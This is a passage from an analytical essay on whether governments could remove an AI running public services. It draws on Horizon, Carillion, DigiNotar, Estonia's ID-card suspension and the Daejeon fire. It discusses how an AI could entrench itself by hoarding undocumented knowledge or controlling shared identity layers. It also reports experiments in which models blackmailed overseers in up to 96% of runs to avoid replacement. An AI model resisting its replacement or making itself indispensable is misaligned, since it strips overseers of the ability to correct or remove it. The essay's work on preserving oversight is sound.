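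In 2019 a High Court judge found that Horizon was "not remotely robust", as Stotles' *The Fujitsu Post Office Contract* recounts. He was describing the original version and thought better of later ones. In 2021 the Post Office announced that it would leave Horizon altogether. That year it also published a notice extending Fujitsu's contract to March 2024, with an option for one more year, and asked the company to help with an orderly transfer. The Post Office abandoned its own replacement project in 2024. A further notice extended the contract to March 2026.

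The latest extension runs to 31 March 2027 and costs £41 million before tax, according to the Post Office's *1 Year Extension of the Horizon Services Agreement* (2025). It brings the total value of the contract, originally about £847 million, to nearly £2.5 billion. The notice allows for a further extension of 6 to 12 months, and the Post Office has since agreed dates for a handover in summer 2027, more than seven years after the judgment.

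The Post Office gives technical reasons for the delay. Horizon combines systems for financial services, banking, government services, mail and retail in one old program written in outdated versions of programming languages. No product on the market could do all five jobs without a lot of adaptation. But the Post Office had a legal motive to stress the difficulty, because the regulation it relied on allows this kind of extension only where technical or economic reasons prevent a change of supplier. The years of missed dates are better evidence that replacement was slow.

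In *Letter from Dan Walton to Simon Oldnall*, Walton (2024), Fujitsu's head of the Post Office account, urged the Post Office to appoint an exit manager and start planning to take over the services. He complained that it was "instead focussed on seeking to secure an extension". Fujitsu's reputation was damaged, so it had reason to put such a complaint on record. Even so, a supplier that presses its customer to plan for its departure is not entrenching itself, and the Post Office still could not do without Fujitsu.

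According to Stotles, a 2014 review by the accountants Deloitte found that branch records in Horizon could be altered remotely, and the Post Office dropped follow-up work by the same firm in 2016. The people who dropped it may have wanted to protect the convictions, the organisation or themselves more than the software. If they meant to keep Horizon in place, this was entrenchment by the customer. Whatever their motive, dropping the work helped delay the start of a replacement.

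The Post Office will keep using Horizon, its accounting software, after it changes supplier. Accenture, a consulting firm, is to run Horizon day to day while developing part of its replacement, according to the Post Office's *All suppliers now in place for Horizon replacement programme*. This arrangement may work for accounting software whose faults engineers can repair one at a time, but a misaligned AI would have the same aims under a new operator.

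But the worst harm, the wrongful convictions, ended in 2015, while branches went on using Horizon every day for years afterwards. People had gone to prison because prosecutors and courts treated Horizon's figures as proof of theft, and ending that practice did not require a new accounting system.

The Post Office has meanwhile become dependent on Accenture for back-office systems. In February 2026 it gave the firm a £54 million contract, running until June 2029, without inviting competitors, as The Stack's *Accenture wins competition-free £54m from Post Office* reports. The Post Office explained that the existing monitoring and repair tools were deeply embedded in its operations and that nobody had documented them well enough for another supplier to take over easily. Such gaps in documentation could reflect ordinary dependence or deliberate entrenchment, since engineers may put off writing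 manuals because they are busy or because they want to be needed.

### Managers, mechanics and a network engineer

The economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny worked out how a manager could become hard to dismiss without doing anything that looked like sabotage. In *Management Entrenchment* (1989), they model managers who choose investments that are worth more under their own control than under anyone else's. The most that such a manager can extract from the owners before they would do better to dismiss him is roughly

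value of the firm under the present manager − value under the best replacement.

Suppose a manager can build one of two plants. The first would be worth 100 whoever ran it. The second would be worth 90 under him and 60 under the best alternative manager. The owners would prefer the first plant. But once the second exists, dismissing him would cost them 30, so he can demand up to 30 in pay or favours and still keep his job. If he takes all of it, the owners are left with 60.

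An AI administration could face a similar choice between storing its case files in a standard format that any official or rival system could read and storing them in compressed notes that only it could use well. The model applies even if the AI doesn't want higher pay, because the same gap of 30 raises the cost of removing it and makes a threat of removal less credible. The model also assumes that the owners can't block the second plant. Overseers who required an estimate of how well each design would work under a replacement would at least see the gap before paying for the design.

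The sociologist Michel Crozier found people protecting their position by controlling information. *The Bureaucratic Phenomenon* (1964) describes factories of the French state tobacco monopoly, where rules covered almost everything except machine breakdowns. Production workers lost out when a machine stopped, and only the maintenance workers could repair it. Supervisors didn't know enough to check the repair work. To keep it that way, the maintenance workers passed on their methods by word of mouth, and the written instructions and plans had disappeared from the factories.

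Crozier concluded that power goes to whoever controls the uncertainty that remains after the rules have settled everything else. This goes further than Weber's point about officials' expert knowledge because it predicts where the power will lie. An AI running a benefits agency would gain little power from routine payments, which a simple program could repeat, and more from unusual cases. However, the factory mechanics Crozier studied used their position mainly to protect their independence, and they did not run the factories.

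A neural network's skills are also hard to write down, even if nobody hides them, so ordinary dependence could put overseers in the same position as Crozier's supervisors.

In July 2008 Terry Childs, a network engineer for the city of San Francisco, refused to give his superiors the passwords to a network that carried much of the city government's traffic. The network kept running, but nobody else could change its settings, and he had set up some of the equipment so that restarting it was risky. He said he was protecting the network from people who weren't competent to run it. The police arrested him, and after more than a week in jail he gave the passwords to Mayor Gavin Newsom, who had come to see him. A jury convicted him in 2010, and he received a four-year sentence.

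San Francisco's residents could have used city services all week without noticing anything wrong. A working service is therefore weak evidence that overseers still control the AI running it. They could test their control by regularly changing the AI's passwords and permissions while relations are good. The city had leverage over Childs that a government would not have over software, but a government that owns the computers can search them for stored passwords, which it cannot do with an engineer's memory.

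People can entrench an AI without the AI taking part. A supplier might make it expensive to export case records, or train the agency's staff only on its own product. An agency head who has promised large savings might close the fallback so that no successor could reverse the decision. Testing the AI would not reveal any of this, because the AI itself might behave well. Overseers would have to read the contract and ask who benefits if the AI is hard to remove.

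### Models that face replacement

In experiments, some models have taken drastic steps to avoid being replaced. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues, working with the AI company Anthropic, extended the blackmail test of Claude to 16 models from several developers. In one version, a fictional company was about to replace the model and had also changed direction in a way that conflicted with the model's assigned goal. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

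The researchers built the scenario to leave the models few other ways of preventing the replacement, so these rates can't predict behaviour in an ordinary office. The models may also have treated the scenario as fiction, although Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real, compared with 6.5% where it said it was being tested. Suspecting a test seems to have made this model behave better, which is a reason to distrust good results in tests of entrenchment too.

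Blackmail and the shutdown resistance that Schlatter and colleagues observed are both reactions to an immediate threat. Entrenchment in a public agency would probably happen through hundreds of ordinary choices over months when nobody was threatening to remove the AI. Neither experiment let a model make itself hard to replace in this way, so neither can show whether models would do it.

A direct test would take longer. Researchers could have several copies of a model each reorganise a simulated office over what appeared to be two years. They would tell only half of the copies that another system would take over at the end, then measure how long new staff needed to bring each office back to an acceptable level of service. If the offices run by the warned copies took 90 days to recover and the others took 60, the warning would have made the model harder to replace. The researchers would still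 have to look at what the copies did, because an honest model might also respond to the warning by finishing cases instead of writing manuals.

### Handover with and without cooperation

An AI that has become indispensable through ordinary dependence can help with its own replacement. It can describe each unfinished case, list the programs it is connected to, and train the people who will take over. Its records should be accurate even if it is misaligned in some other way. For example, a benefits AI that wears claimants down by repeatedly asking for more documents would have logged every request, since it had no reason to hide them. Officials could use the log to find the people who gave up.

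Cooperation makes a handover safer but not necessarily quick. Fujitsu, the departing supplier, is working with Accenture to transfer "the knowledge, ways of working and key people" needed to run Horizon, according to the Post Office's *Horizon Replacement Programme*. The Post Office named Accenture in May 2026, and the handover will take more than a year even with Fujitsu's help.

If the AI or its supplier has tried to make removal difficult, overseers can't rely on its account of the work. Suppose there are 200,000 unfinished cases, and an official needs five minutes to check a trustworthy summary of a case but an hour to reconstruct it from the original documents. If the summaries can't be trusted, each case takes 55 minutes longer, which adds about 183,000 hours in total. That would take 500 officials more than ten weeks, on top of the time they need to learn the job.

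Overseers would also need to be careful about giving notice. With ordinary dependence, announcing a replacement a year ahead gives everyone time to prepare, but an AI or supplier bent on staying could use that year to make itself harder to remove. Overseers who don't know which they face could, before giving notice, have a small team take over a few hundred cases using only the records the AI has left, and check a sample against the original documents. If the team takes much longer than the AI predicted, the AI's estimate was wrong, though it may have been an honest mistake by a system that had never had to explain its work.

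## Shared identity and payment layers that tie services together

A small team that took over a few hundred benefit cases would still have to log in to the records, confirm each claimant's identity and send the money. Governments increasingly run a shared layer for each of these jobs, meaning one system that many separate services need in order to work. If an AI runs a shared layer, overseers may be unable to remove it from one service without stopping the others.

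### From login to payment

Estonia has one of the most heavily used identity layers in the world. *Estonian electronic identity ecosystem* (2025), an overview by the state's Information System Authority (RIA), describes how it works. The police first establish who a person is and register their name and national identification number. They then issue a card whose chip holds a secret key. An electronic certificate links the matching public key to the person.

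To log in to a service, the holder puts the card in a reader and types a PIN, and the chip uses the secret key to generate a response that no other card could produce. The service checks the response against the public key and confirms with the firm managing the certificates that the card's certificate is still valid. People therefore prove their identity to the state once, in person, and every later login relies on that proof.

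The agency next collects the facts it needs, such as income and address, from other agencies' registers. In Estonia, these pass through a data exchange called X-Road. If the agency owes the person money, it sends a payment order through a system it shares with other agencies and banks. One such system is the European Central Bank's T2, whose failure in 2025 delayed wages and benefits.

A simple chart shows what three services might have in common:

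- **Benefits:** claimant's identity check → data exchange → decision → payment system → bank account
- **Ambulances:** dispatcher's identity check → data exchange → patient's address and records → crew
- **Licences:** applicant's identity check → data exchange → decision → payment system (for the fee) → licence

If the payment system fails, benefits and licences stop, but dispatchers can keep working. If the identity check fails, all three services stop, even if they belong to different ministries and share no staff or buildings. Engineers at each agency would find nothing wrong with their own software.

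Under Estonia's rules, public bodies should not build their own login modules. RIA explains that this makes their systems simpler and cheaper, because the state already handles identification. This is a sensible way to save money, but it also creates an ordinary dependence, since no agency has a separate login to fall back on.

### Using, running and repairing a layer

An AI that only uses a shared layer is fairly easy to remove from it. For example, if the AI decides licence applications, overseers can cancel its credentials and give officials access instead, without interrupting anyone else's identity checks.

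An AI that runs the layer enrols people, blocks suspicious logins, approves data requests and releases payments. Halting it stops this work for every agency at once. The extent of the disruption depends on how much of the work needs judgement. Simple software can check a key against a certificate, so most people might still be able to log in. People who had lost a card or whose account the AI had blocked would get no help.

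An AI might also be the only one able to repair a layer that ordinary software runs. Halting it would then change nothing until something broke. If serious faults come at random, once every *m* days on average, the chance of getting through *t* days without one is

e^(−t/m).

Suppose overseers need 60 days to train engineers who could do the repairs. If a serious fault occurs every 50 days on average, they have a 30% chance of finishing the training before one occurs. If faults average one a year, the chance is 85%. They could improve the odds by postponing all upgrades, since an upgrade caused the Optus outage.

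### The Daejeon fire

On the evening of 26 September 2025, a fire broke out at the main data centre of South Korea's National Information Resources Service, in Daejeon, while workers were moving lithium-ion batteries. It brought 647 government systems to a halt, according to Asia Business Daily's *Administrative System Recovery Rate at 7.3%*. The fire directly damaged only 96 of them. Operators suspended the other 551 as a precaution, because the air conditioning they all depended on had shut down, along with the humidity control.

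The Korea Times' *Citizens brace for prolonged disruptions after blaze knocks out gov't data center* reports that 436 of the 647 systems served the public and 211 were internal. Mobile identity cards stopped working, and so did Government24, the main portal for official documents. One person had to postpone a contract for moving house because they could not get a copy of a registration record. The disruption also affected banks, because many of their services relied on the state to verify customers. They reported failures in opening accounts by phone, issuing digital certificates and registering passwords.

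Each failure also made the others harder to cope with. Officials lost access to their internal work network and email, and some turned to private messaging apps. People who wanted to object to a decision about their consumer coupons couldn't do it online, because the petition portal was down too. Someone whose benefit is late can often borrow for a week, but not from a new bank that can't confirm who they are. If officials estimated a service's tolerance time by considering that service alone, the estimate may therefore be too long when the identity layer fails.

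The interior ministry gave priority to the systems it graded as most important for public safety, property and the economy. By the morning of 29 September it had restored 47 systems, including mobile identity, Government24, a system for reporting emergencies to the fire service, the post office's financial services and the state's budget system. By 6 October it had restored 157, about a quarter of the original count. Officials had at first warned that recovery could take up to two weeks. The ministry announced full recovery on 30 December, after 95 days, according to Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure*.

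The final total was 709 systems, so the government apparently had no complete list of what the building contained when the fire started. Some losses were permanent, including the work officials kept on G-Drive, a cloud service that had no backup.

The first 47 systems came back quickly because the fire had not reached their floors and engineers only had to restart them, so their recovery is little guide to how long it would take to replace an AI. The 96 damaged systems are a closer comparison, since engineers had to rebuild them on a cloud service at another centre, in Daegu, but the government wanted the same systems back and had no reason to distrust them. The order of restoration is more directly useful, because overseers who shut down an AI across many services would also need to know which to bring back first, and they would have to restore the identity check before the services that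 rely on it.

### Estonia suspends its own identity cards

Estonia's government withdrew part of an identity layer in 2017. On 30 August, an international team of researchers warned RIA of a flaw in the chips of about 800,000 identity cards, held by more than half the population. The flaw made it possible to calculate a card's secret key from its public key, so anyone with enough computing power could in theory have impersonated the holder, according to RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017).

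Revoking the certificates at once would have disrupted health records, tax services, financial transactions and document exchange between government offices, according to *ROCA Vulnerability and State-Provided Electronic Identification* (Valtna-Dvořák, 2020), a thesis based on 32 interviews with people who handled the crisis. Officials decided to leave the flawed cards in use while they built a repair, knowing that the researchers would publish their work on 30 October. In the meantime, Estonia held local elections in which a record number of people voted online.

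Two earlier design choices made the repair possible. The cards contained a second kind of cryptography that did not have the flaw, and holders could renew their certificates from a computer at home. RIA's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) concedes that the country would have suffered much more if the chips had held only one kind. According to Cybernetica's *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case*, the engineers soon settled on switching to the second kind, mainly because there was no alternative. They spent most of their time building and testing the software and getting other organisations' systems to accept the new certificates.

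RIA released the update on 25 October. Mass renewal began on 31 October and immediately ran into technical problems. At midnight on 3 November, 65 days after the warning, the police suspended the certificates of 760,000 cards. Because this was a suspension, holders could still renew their certificates and keep using the same card. The cards also remained valid as physical identity documents.

For the first weekend, the government reserved renewals for about 35,000 people who needed the card for their work, including doctors, justice officials and civil registry staff. The Estonian government (2017) said health and social services had spent the previous two months preparing to work without the cards, though it still expected some disruption in hospitals. Valtna-Dvořák's interviewees said that in practice, attempts to give some users priority in online renewal failed for technical reasons.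 People who rarely used their cards electronically also crowded the police offices and held up people who depended on theirs.

By 8 December, 327,000 people had renewed, equal to 43% of the number of suspended cards. This understates the recovery, because many of the cards had never been used online and about 120,000 belonged to children, according to RIA's *120 000 ID-cards have been updated*. By the end of March 2018, the figure was 494,000, or 95% of the affected cards that people used electronically (RIA, *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed*, 2018). RIA knew of no case of anyone exploiting the flaw.

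So a government can withdraw a layer that most of its services need, if it prepares the substitute first. But Estonia could wait 65 days because an attack would have been expensive and nobody was known to have tried one. A misaligned AI that ran the layer would be doing harm throughout a wait that long. Estonia also distributed the update through the identity system itself. If an AI ran that system, the overseers would be relying on it to distribute its own replacement.

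The crisis also exposed how little the government had known about its dependence on the card. Earlier in 2017, officials ran an exercise in which they asked public bodies how much they relied on it, and only one reported even a mild dependence. When officials asked again during the crisis, this time about revoking every card, "everyone had dependencies", according to one interviewee. Participants in a 2015 exercise had worked through a scenario with 390,000 faulty certificates, but they thought it unlikely and did not take it seriously. If overseers use a questionnaire to estimate how much disruption removing an AI from a shared layer would cause, their estimate could be far too low.

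### A certificate firm the Dutch state stopped trusting

In 2011 the Dutch government lost trust in DigiNotar, a company whose certificates secured government websites and the automatic links between agencies' computers. Notaries also used the certificates to sign documents. That summer an intruder broke into DigiNotar's network. The government learned of the problem from its German counterparts because DigiNotar had not reported the break-in.

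*Black Tulip*, a report by the security company Fox-IT (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), found that the intruder had compromised all eight of DigiNotar's certificate servers, including the one that issued certificates for the government. The investigators identified 531 false certificates but could not rule out others. DigiNotar had kept its logs on the same servers, and the intruder had tampered with them, so the absence of suspicious entries proved nothing. Overseers would have the same difficulty with a misaligned AI that kept the records of its own identity checks.

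The Dutch cabinet withdrew its trust in DigiNotar on 2 September and took over the running of its certificate systems that night. The government's *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)* (2011), a series of letters to parliament, explains that revoking all the certificates at once would probably have broken many of the links between computers. With its own people in charge, the government could revoke them in phases and watch for false ones. It also asked Microsoft to delay, in the Netherlands only, an update that would make computers reject DigiNotar's certificates, and Microsoft agreed to one week.

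The update arrived on 13 September and caused only limited disruption. Three days later, the Dutch government told parliament that the online service desks of a few municipalities had had problems and that lawyers had already gone back to exchanging paper documents with the courts. The tax authority promised leniency to people who filed late because of the incident, which lengthened the tolerance time.

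The land registry kept working after the notaries' certificates lost their legal force on 28 September. It held each electronic filing for 24 hours so that the supposed sender could withdraw a forgery, and it asked notaries to sign a printed list of the day's filings and post it back. It also had a plan ready for switching entirely to paper. The Dutch government reported that these measures caused some delay but no serious disruption, and it expected normal service by 1 November, 60 days after the takeover.

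The gradual approach had drawbacks. Nico van Eijk, a professor of information law, points out in SCL's *The DigiNotar Case* (2013) that the government let possibly compromised transactions continue, and that the takeover seems to have lacked a legal basis. Other firms already sold the same kind of certificate, an advantage that the overseers of an AI might not have. Payments, the railways and Schiphol airport were unaffected. Even so, one replacement supplier, KPN/Getronics, had to expand its production very quickly, according to a later letter from the Dutch government.

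The takeover is still an important precedent because it replaced the people in charge of a layer without stopping it. Overseers could try something similar with an AI by leaving the identity software running and putting officials in charge of approvals and blocked accounts. They would need people who understood the software, and they would have to be sure the AI had not altered it.

### How removing the AI from licensing could cost 95

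In the earlier three-function example, the overseers could credibly threaten to remove the AI from licensing, because they would lose 5 to avoid losing 15. Suppose the AI also runs the identity layer. The overseers could take back licensing decisions and still lose 5, but the AI would still decide whose identity passes the check. If it had been wearing applicants down by asking for more documents, it could get the same result by repeatedly telling them to prove who they are.

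If 12 of the 15 units of harm came through the identity check, taking back the decisions would avoid only 3. To avoid the other 12, the overseers would have to remove the AI from the layer, which would stop all three services.

| What the overseers do | Cost | Harm avoided | Credible threat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the AI from licensing, when it does not run the layer | 5 | 15 | Yes |
| Remove the AI from licensing, when it runs the layer | 5 | 3 | No |
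| Remove the AI from the layer | 95 | 45 | No |

Overseers can then no longer withdraw the AI one function at a time, so premise 5 of the argument about empty threats, that they can only stop everything or stop nothing, is true in practice. A finance ministry that wanted a single login for every service could have caused this years earlier, without any scheming by the AI.

The result depends on where the harm comes from. If 12 of the 15 units came from the licensing decisions and 3 from the identity check, the overseers would lose 5 units to avoid 12, so the smaller threat would still be credible.

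The figure of 95 is also uncertain. It is too low if banks and other private firms rely on the layer, as they did in South Korea, or if the staff who are meant to take over a service can't log in either. It is too high if the layer can run for a while without the AI. If officials took over the layer, as the Dutch government did, and kept enough of it working to prevent two thirds of the damage, the figure would fall to about 32. That is less than the 45 units of harm from keeping the AI, so the threat would be credible again.

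### Whether a second identity system would help

A shared layer can have alternatives, though. Estonians could already use Mobile-ID, which keeps the secret keys on a phone's SIM card and did not have the flaw. RIA now advises people to hold more than one kind of electronic identity for this reason.

In 2017 Mobile-ID, the alternative to the identity card, helped fewer people than it might have because telecom companies could activate it only for customers with a valid identity card certificate. Anyone who had waited until the suspension had to visit a police office first. The number of Mobile-ID users rose by 26,000 during the crisis, to 160,000. Even if all 160,000 held an affected card, they would have made up only 31% of the roughly 520,000 people who used those cards electronically.

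In the three-function example, an alternative that protected 31% of people would reduce the harm of removing the AI from the layer from 95 to about 66, which is still more than 45. This assumes that everyone would otherwise be harmed equally. The alternative would have to cover at least 53% of people before the threat to remove the AI became credible. The real threshold is probably higher, because people who have not set up a second identity may also be those who would cope worst without the first.

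An alternative can also share a weak point with the system it is supposed to replace. One company, SK ID Solutions, managed the certificates for both the card and Mobile-ID, and Valtna-Dvořák's interviewees recognised it as a single point of failure. In 2025 it still managed the certificates for every kind of electronic identity in use, including Smart-ID, a newer phone app, though another company, Zetes, was due to take over certificates for new cards from the end of that year. If an AI had managed the certificates at SK, switching from the card to a phone would have left people dependent on the same AI.

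Every service must also be ready to accept the alternative. In 2017 many institutions said they could not adapt their systems to the repaired cards before the end of the year, and some had to stop their daily work. X-Road had no alternative. The interviewees suggested that the state should be ready to build one quickly if needed, which would be cheaper than maintaining a duplicate but would leave services without one while engineers built it. After the fire, South Korea chose instead to pay in advance, and its parliament approved 343 billion won for better disaster recovery systems and for gradually moving out of the ageing Daejeon centre.

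The Dutch land registry managed with printed lists, handwritten signatures and the post. By 2018 Estonia used its national ID card for nearly 5,000 services, and the Estonian Information System Authority (RIA) judged that face-to-face checks and handwritten signatures were no longer an acceptable alternative for most of them.

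## Carillion's collapse in 2018 and the state takeover of its services

In 2011 the Dutch government replaced the people in charge of DigiNotar's certificate systems and kept the systems running. The British government did much the same in January 2018 with Carillion, a far larger company that built roads, railways and hospitals and provided facilities management (cleaning, catering and repairs). Carillion went into liquidation on 15 January with about 18,200 employees in the UK and around 420 contracts with public bodies, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the government's handling of the collapse of Carillion* (2018). Its staff worked in hospitals, hundreds of schools, 50 prisons and, with partner firms, about 320 military sites.

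Other companies did the same kinds of work as Carillion, which had about 6% of central government's facilities management and 11% of its construction. But no rival could have sent thousands of trained people to Carillion's sites overnight, so the services could continue after the collapse only with an interim arrangement until new suppliers took over.

### Six months of planning

On 10 July 2017 Carillion announced that it was setting aside £845 million for losses on its contracts. The figure surprised the Cabinet Office, the ministry that oversees the government's largest suppliers, because it contradicted what the company had been telling officials. Ten days later officials began planning for Carillion's failure.

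Officials first had to find out what Carillion did for the state. The government's main contracts database left out councils, schools, hospitals and Network Rail, which runs the railway tracks. The Cabinet Office therefore asked Carillion for the missing information and had a working list by the end of August. In September it asked public bodies for contingency plans. Many missed the November deadline, and in December a minister wrote to demand the plans.

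The Cabinet Office eventually received 65 plans from 26 bodies, fewer than it had sought. Hospitals sent day-by-day instructions, but 16 of the 26 bodies gave no cost for the option they preferred. The other ten estimated costs totalling £238 million, including a worst-case £147 million from Network Rail. Planning was weakest for schools in England, which held about three quarters of the contracts. Officials were still seeking information from schools and councils on the day Carillion collapsed.

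Carillion prepared even less. From October the Cabinet Office asked it to plan how services would continue if it failed, but the company concentrated on saving itself. Two days before it collapsed, it told officials that its complexity and lack of money had prevented any meaningful planning. Later contract reforms tried to correct this lack of planning.

The company did have some leverage. In November the Cabinet Office proposed to rate it "high risk", the worst rating a supplier could have. Carillion replied that this would unnerve its lenders and might cause its collapse, and officials dropped the idea. They lost little, since they were already getting the financial information that the rating would have entitled them to. Still, a fairly mild sanction was hard to use because it could have triggered the company's collapse before contingency plans were ready.

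### Contracts after the warning

The government was less careless than UK Parliament's *Collapse of Carillion inquiry* suggests in its account of Carillion receiving another £1.9 billion of work after the July warning. The Ministry of Defence signed its two contracts before the warning, and Carillion announced them later. HS2, the state company building a high-speed railway, approved contracts worth £1.3 billion before the warning and signed them soon after. It reran its financial tests before signing, but Carillion passed because the tests relied on accounts published in March. Procurement rules did not allow public bodies to exclude a bidder because of its risk rating. In all but one case, partner firms had to finish the work if Carillion failed.

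Network Rail's decision is a better example of dependence. In November, after a second profit warning, it let Carillion go ahead with the next phase of rail electrification. Changing contractor would have meant holding a new competition and repeating the design work, which would have cost more and taken longer. At each phase, Network Rail had a sensible reason to keep the same company for the next. An agency with doubts about its AI could extend the system's work for the same reason.

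### Why the government could refuse a rescue

Carillion asked for help on 31 December. By mid-January it wanted £223 million to keep going until April, made up of £160 million in loans or guarantees and £63 million in postponed tax. It also asked for up to £125 million towards an unfinished hospital and for help in shedding £2.6 billion of pension liabilities. It said that without support, insolvency would be "very disorderly and value destructive" and would threaten services, jobs and "even the physical safety of workers and the public". In Schelling's terms this was a warning rather than a threat, because without support Carillion would fail whether it wanted to or not.

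Officials and the accounting firm PwC spent about a week estimating the cost of four options. A rescue would put £233 million to £267 million at risk. A "trading liquidation", in which the company closed but the state paid for its services to continue, would cost £314 million to £374 million. Liquidation without that support would cost £658 million to £678 million. Selling parts of the company first might have cost almost nothing, but finding buyers would have taken months.

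The government chose the trading liquidation, although it looked more expensive than the rescue. Officials distrusted Carillion's business plan and expected the company to ask for more money later. They also feared that other struggling suppliers would ask to be rescued too. And if a rescue failed, the government would lose its money and still have to pay for a liquidation.

The effect of that last risk depends on the kind of liquidation that would follow. The table uses the midpoint of each range to show the probability of failure above which refusing the rescue was cheaper. It assumes that a failed rescue would lose the full £250 million.

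| Alternative to the rescue | If a rescued Carillion repaid the money | If it never repaid |
|---|---|---|
| Trading liquidation (£344 million) | 58% | 27% |
| Liquidation without support (£668 million) | 73% | 63% |

Officials worried that Carillion and its lenders would have little incentive to repay, so the right-hand column is more relevant. On those figures, the ability to keep services running cut the threshold from 63% to 27%, so even a government that was only moderately pessimistic about the company could justify refusing. The estimates were rough, and the table includes only money. Including the harm to patients and pupils would have made liquidation without support look even worse, and the ability to avoid it more valuable.

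On 14 January officials told Carillion they would not support it. Its main lenders then refused too, and the next day its directors applied to the High Court for liquidation.

### The same staff, under the Official Receiver

The court appointed the Official Receiver, a public official who winds up failed companies, as Carillion's liquidator, with PwC staff as special managers. The Insolvency Service, which employs the Official Receiver, said Carillion was the first public limited company to keep trading during liquidation. The Cabinet Office provided £150 million to make that possible and protected the Official Receiver against personal claims.

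The government promised to meet the January payroll and to keep paying staff for as long as they provided services. In its guidance, *Carillion* (2018), it also promised to pay suppliers in full for anything they delivered with the Official Receiver's agreement after the collapse, but for earlier work they had to claim as unsecured creditors. Almost all public customers agreed to carry on. A hospital cleaner could therefore work the same shift as the week before, although the directors no longer controlled the company.

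The contracts then moved to new providers one at a time. Partner firms took over many of the larger building projects, and the Ministry of Justice set up a government company to maintain the prisons. The Official Receiver expected to finish by the end of June but did not have new providers arranged for all 278 contracts until 6 August, according to the government's *Carillion contracts complete transfer* (2018). By then 13,945 employees, or 76%, had moved to new employers, and 2,787 had lost their jobs.

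Replacing Carillion completely took 203 days. Hospitals could not have gone that long without cleaning or meals, but services continued because the existing staff kept working from the first morning. The Official Receiver reported no disruption to essential services, and the Cabinet Office's crisis centre found almost none. Both were judging their own work and may have missed small failures, but they would have been unlikely to miss a hospital closure.

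Construction went less smoothly. Work stopped on two large hospitals, the Midland Metropolitan and the Royal Liverpool, until their investors could find other builders. Patients waited longer for the new buildings, but nobody was yet relying on them for treatment.

### What the £148 million left out

In June 2018 the National Audit Office reported that the liquidation would cost the Cabinet Office an estimated £148 million, less than half of what officials had expected in January. The loss arose mainly because customers' payments would not cover the cost of keeping the services running.

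The estimate left out the 20% premium that some public bodies paid for services after the collapse, what customers spent on replacing Carillion, and about £9 million of other public costs, including finding new training places for apprentices. The largest omission was other people's losses. Carillion's recorded liabilities came to £5.9 billion, including £1.7 billion owed to trade creditors, according to an official answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy*.

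The state has since recovered most of its £150 million. In a letter to Parliament, the Cabinet Office (2024) put its remaining contribution at £34.75 million, although the repayments it listed would leave £33.75 million. The department received nothing more from Carillion in the following financial year, according to its *Annual report and accounts 2024-2025*, which still gave no final cost.

The parent company's creditors have done much worse. In October 2026 the liquidators said they would ask a court to excuse them from setting aside a share for its unsecured creditors, because distributing the money would cost far more than the share was worth (PwC, *Update on anticipated distributions*, 2026). The takeover was cheap for the government partly because suppliers and lenders bore so much of the loss. A government that considered only its own budget when deciding whether to remove an AI could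 likewise underestimate the harm.

### Removing a controller and removing a workforce

In 2018 the British government removed Carillion's directors, who decided what the company did, and kept nearly all of the workforce that carried out those decisions. This made its refusal to rescue the company credible, because the services depended much more on the cleaners, cooks and engineers than on the board. In warning of chaos, Carillion had wrongly assumed that the services would fail with the company.

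The government still depended on contractors in general after Carillion collapsed. Amyas Morse, then head of the National Audit Office, said there were many areas where government "does not have the capacity to do anything else but outsource", according to the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018). The government could let one contractor fail because others could take over its contracts. Similarly, a state might be able to drop any one AI supplier but still be unable to manage without AI.

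An AI that decides benefit claims both manages the work and does it, because it chooses which claims to question and reads the documents. Shutting it down therefore removes the management and the workforce together. To copy the Carillion takeover, overseers would have to keep the AI working and replace whoever directed it.

That could work if the people directing the AI were at fault. Suppose a supplier had secretly instructed the benefits system to steer claimants towards its own loans. Officials could delete the instruction and keep running the system themselves. The British government has already kept a failed technology company's services going in this way. UKCloud, which hosted computer systems for public bodies, went into liquidation in October 2022, and the Cabinet Office expected to fund its services for about six weeks, according to Trendall's *Cabinet Office counts cost of UKCloud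 collapse* (2024). The machines were part of what the state kept, and nobody had reason to think they were harming their users.

The approach fails if the model itself is at fault, as with the benefits AI that wears claimants down. Engineers could retrain it with better measures, but the result would be a different system that they would need to test before anyone relied on it.

Carillion's workers also took their knowledge to their new employers. Someone who had maintained a prison for years still knew its boilers and locks after a new company took over. If an AI has done the equivalent work, much of that knowledge may exist only in the model and in notes that overseers no longer trust.

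Carillion also did not resist its removal. Its directors lobbied hard, but they applied for the liquidation themselves. Its staff mostly needed to know that somebody would pay them, and the government could promise that. Even human workers do not always cooperate with a government, as ministers found at Northern Ireland's power stations in 1974. Overseers could not secure a misaligned AI's cooperation by promising to pay it.

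### What could take the place of the retained staff

If overseers shut down a misaligned AI, they could still keep the ordinary software around it, the records and the people who supervised it.

Suppose that each month a benefits agency pays a million people and decides 40,000 new claims and changes of circumstances. Simple software could repeat last month's payments, so most people would get their money on time. If the agency had 200 supervisors who could each decide five cases a day, they would decide 20,000 in a month of 20 working days. The backlog would grow by 20,000 cases a month and reach 100,000 after five months. The agency would need 400 supervisors to keep up. In emergency dispatch, ordinary software could still show where the ambulances were, but somebody would have to answer every call.

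In 2017 the government had trouble getting complete and accurate records to plan for Carillion's possible failure. It had to get much of its list of contracts from Carillion itself, and it relied on the company's published accounts, which showed a profitable company until the half-year results in September. A draft review for Carillion's lenders later described practices that had made its reported results look better than its underlying performance, though former directors defended most of them as proper or properly disclosed. An agency using an AI to run a service would be safer with its own copy of every case file, made at the time and stored where the AI could not change it.

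The supervisors may be the least reliable of the three. If they have spent years watching error rates and approving summaries, their experience is closer to that of Carillion's directors than its cleaners. An agency that shut down its AI might then be left with its managers but without its workforce, the opposite of what the British government achieved in 2018. The agency could find this out in advance through a trial takeover of a few hundred cases.

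## Withdrawing AI in stages, in part, or one function at a time

An agency could remove its AI without a shutdown by having staff take over a few hundred benefit cases as a trial, then a few thousand, and then the rest. If this worked, it would contradict premise 5 of the argument about empty threats, which is that overseers can only stop everything or stop nothing.

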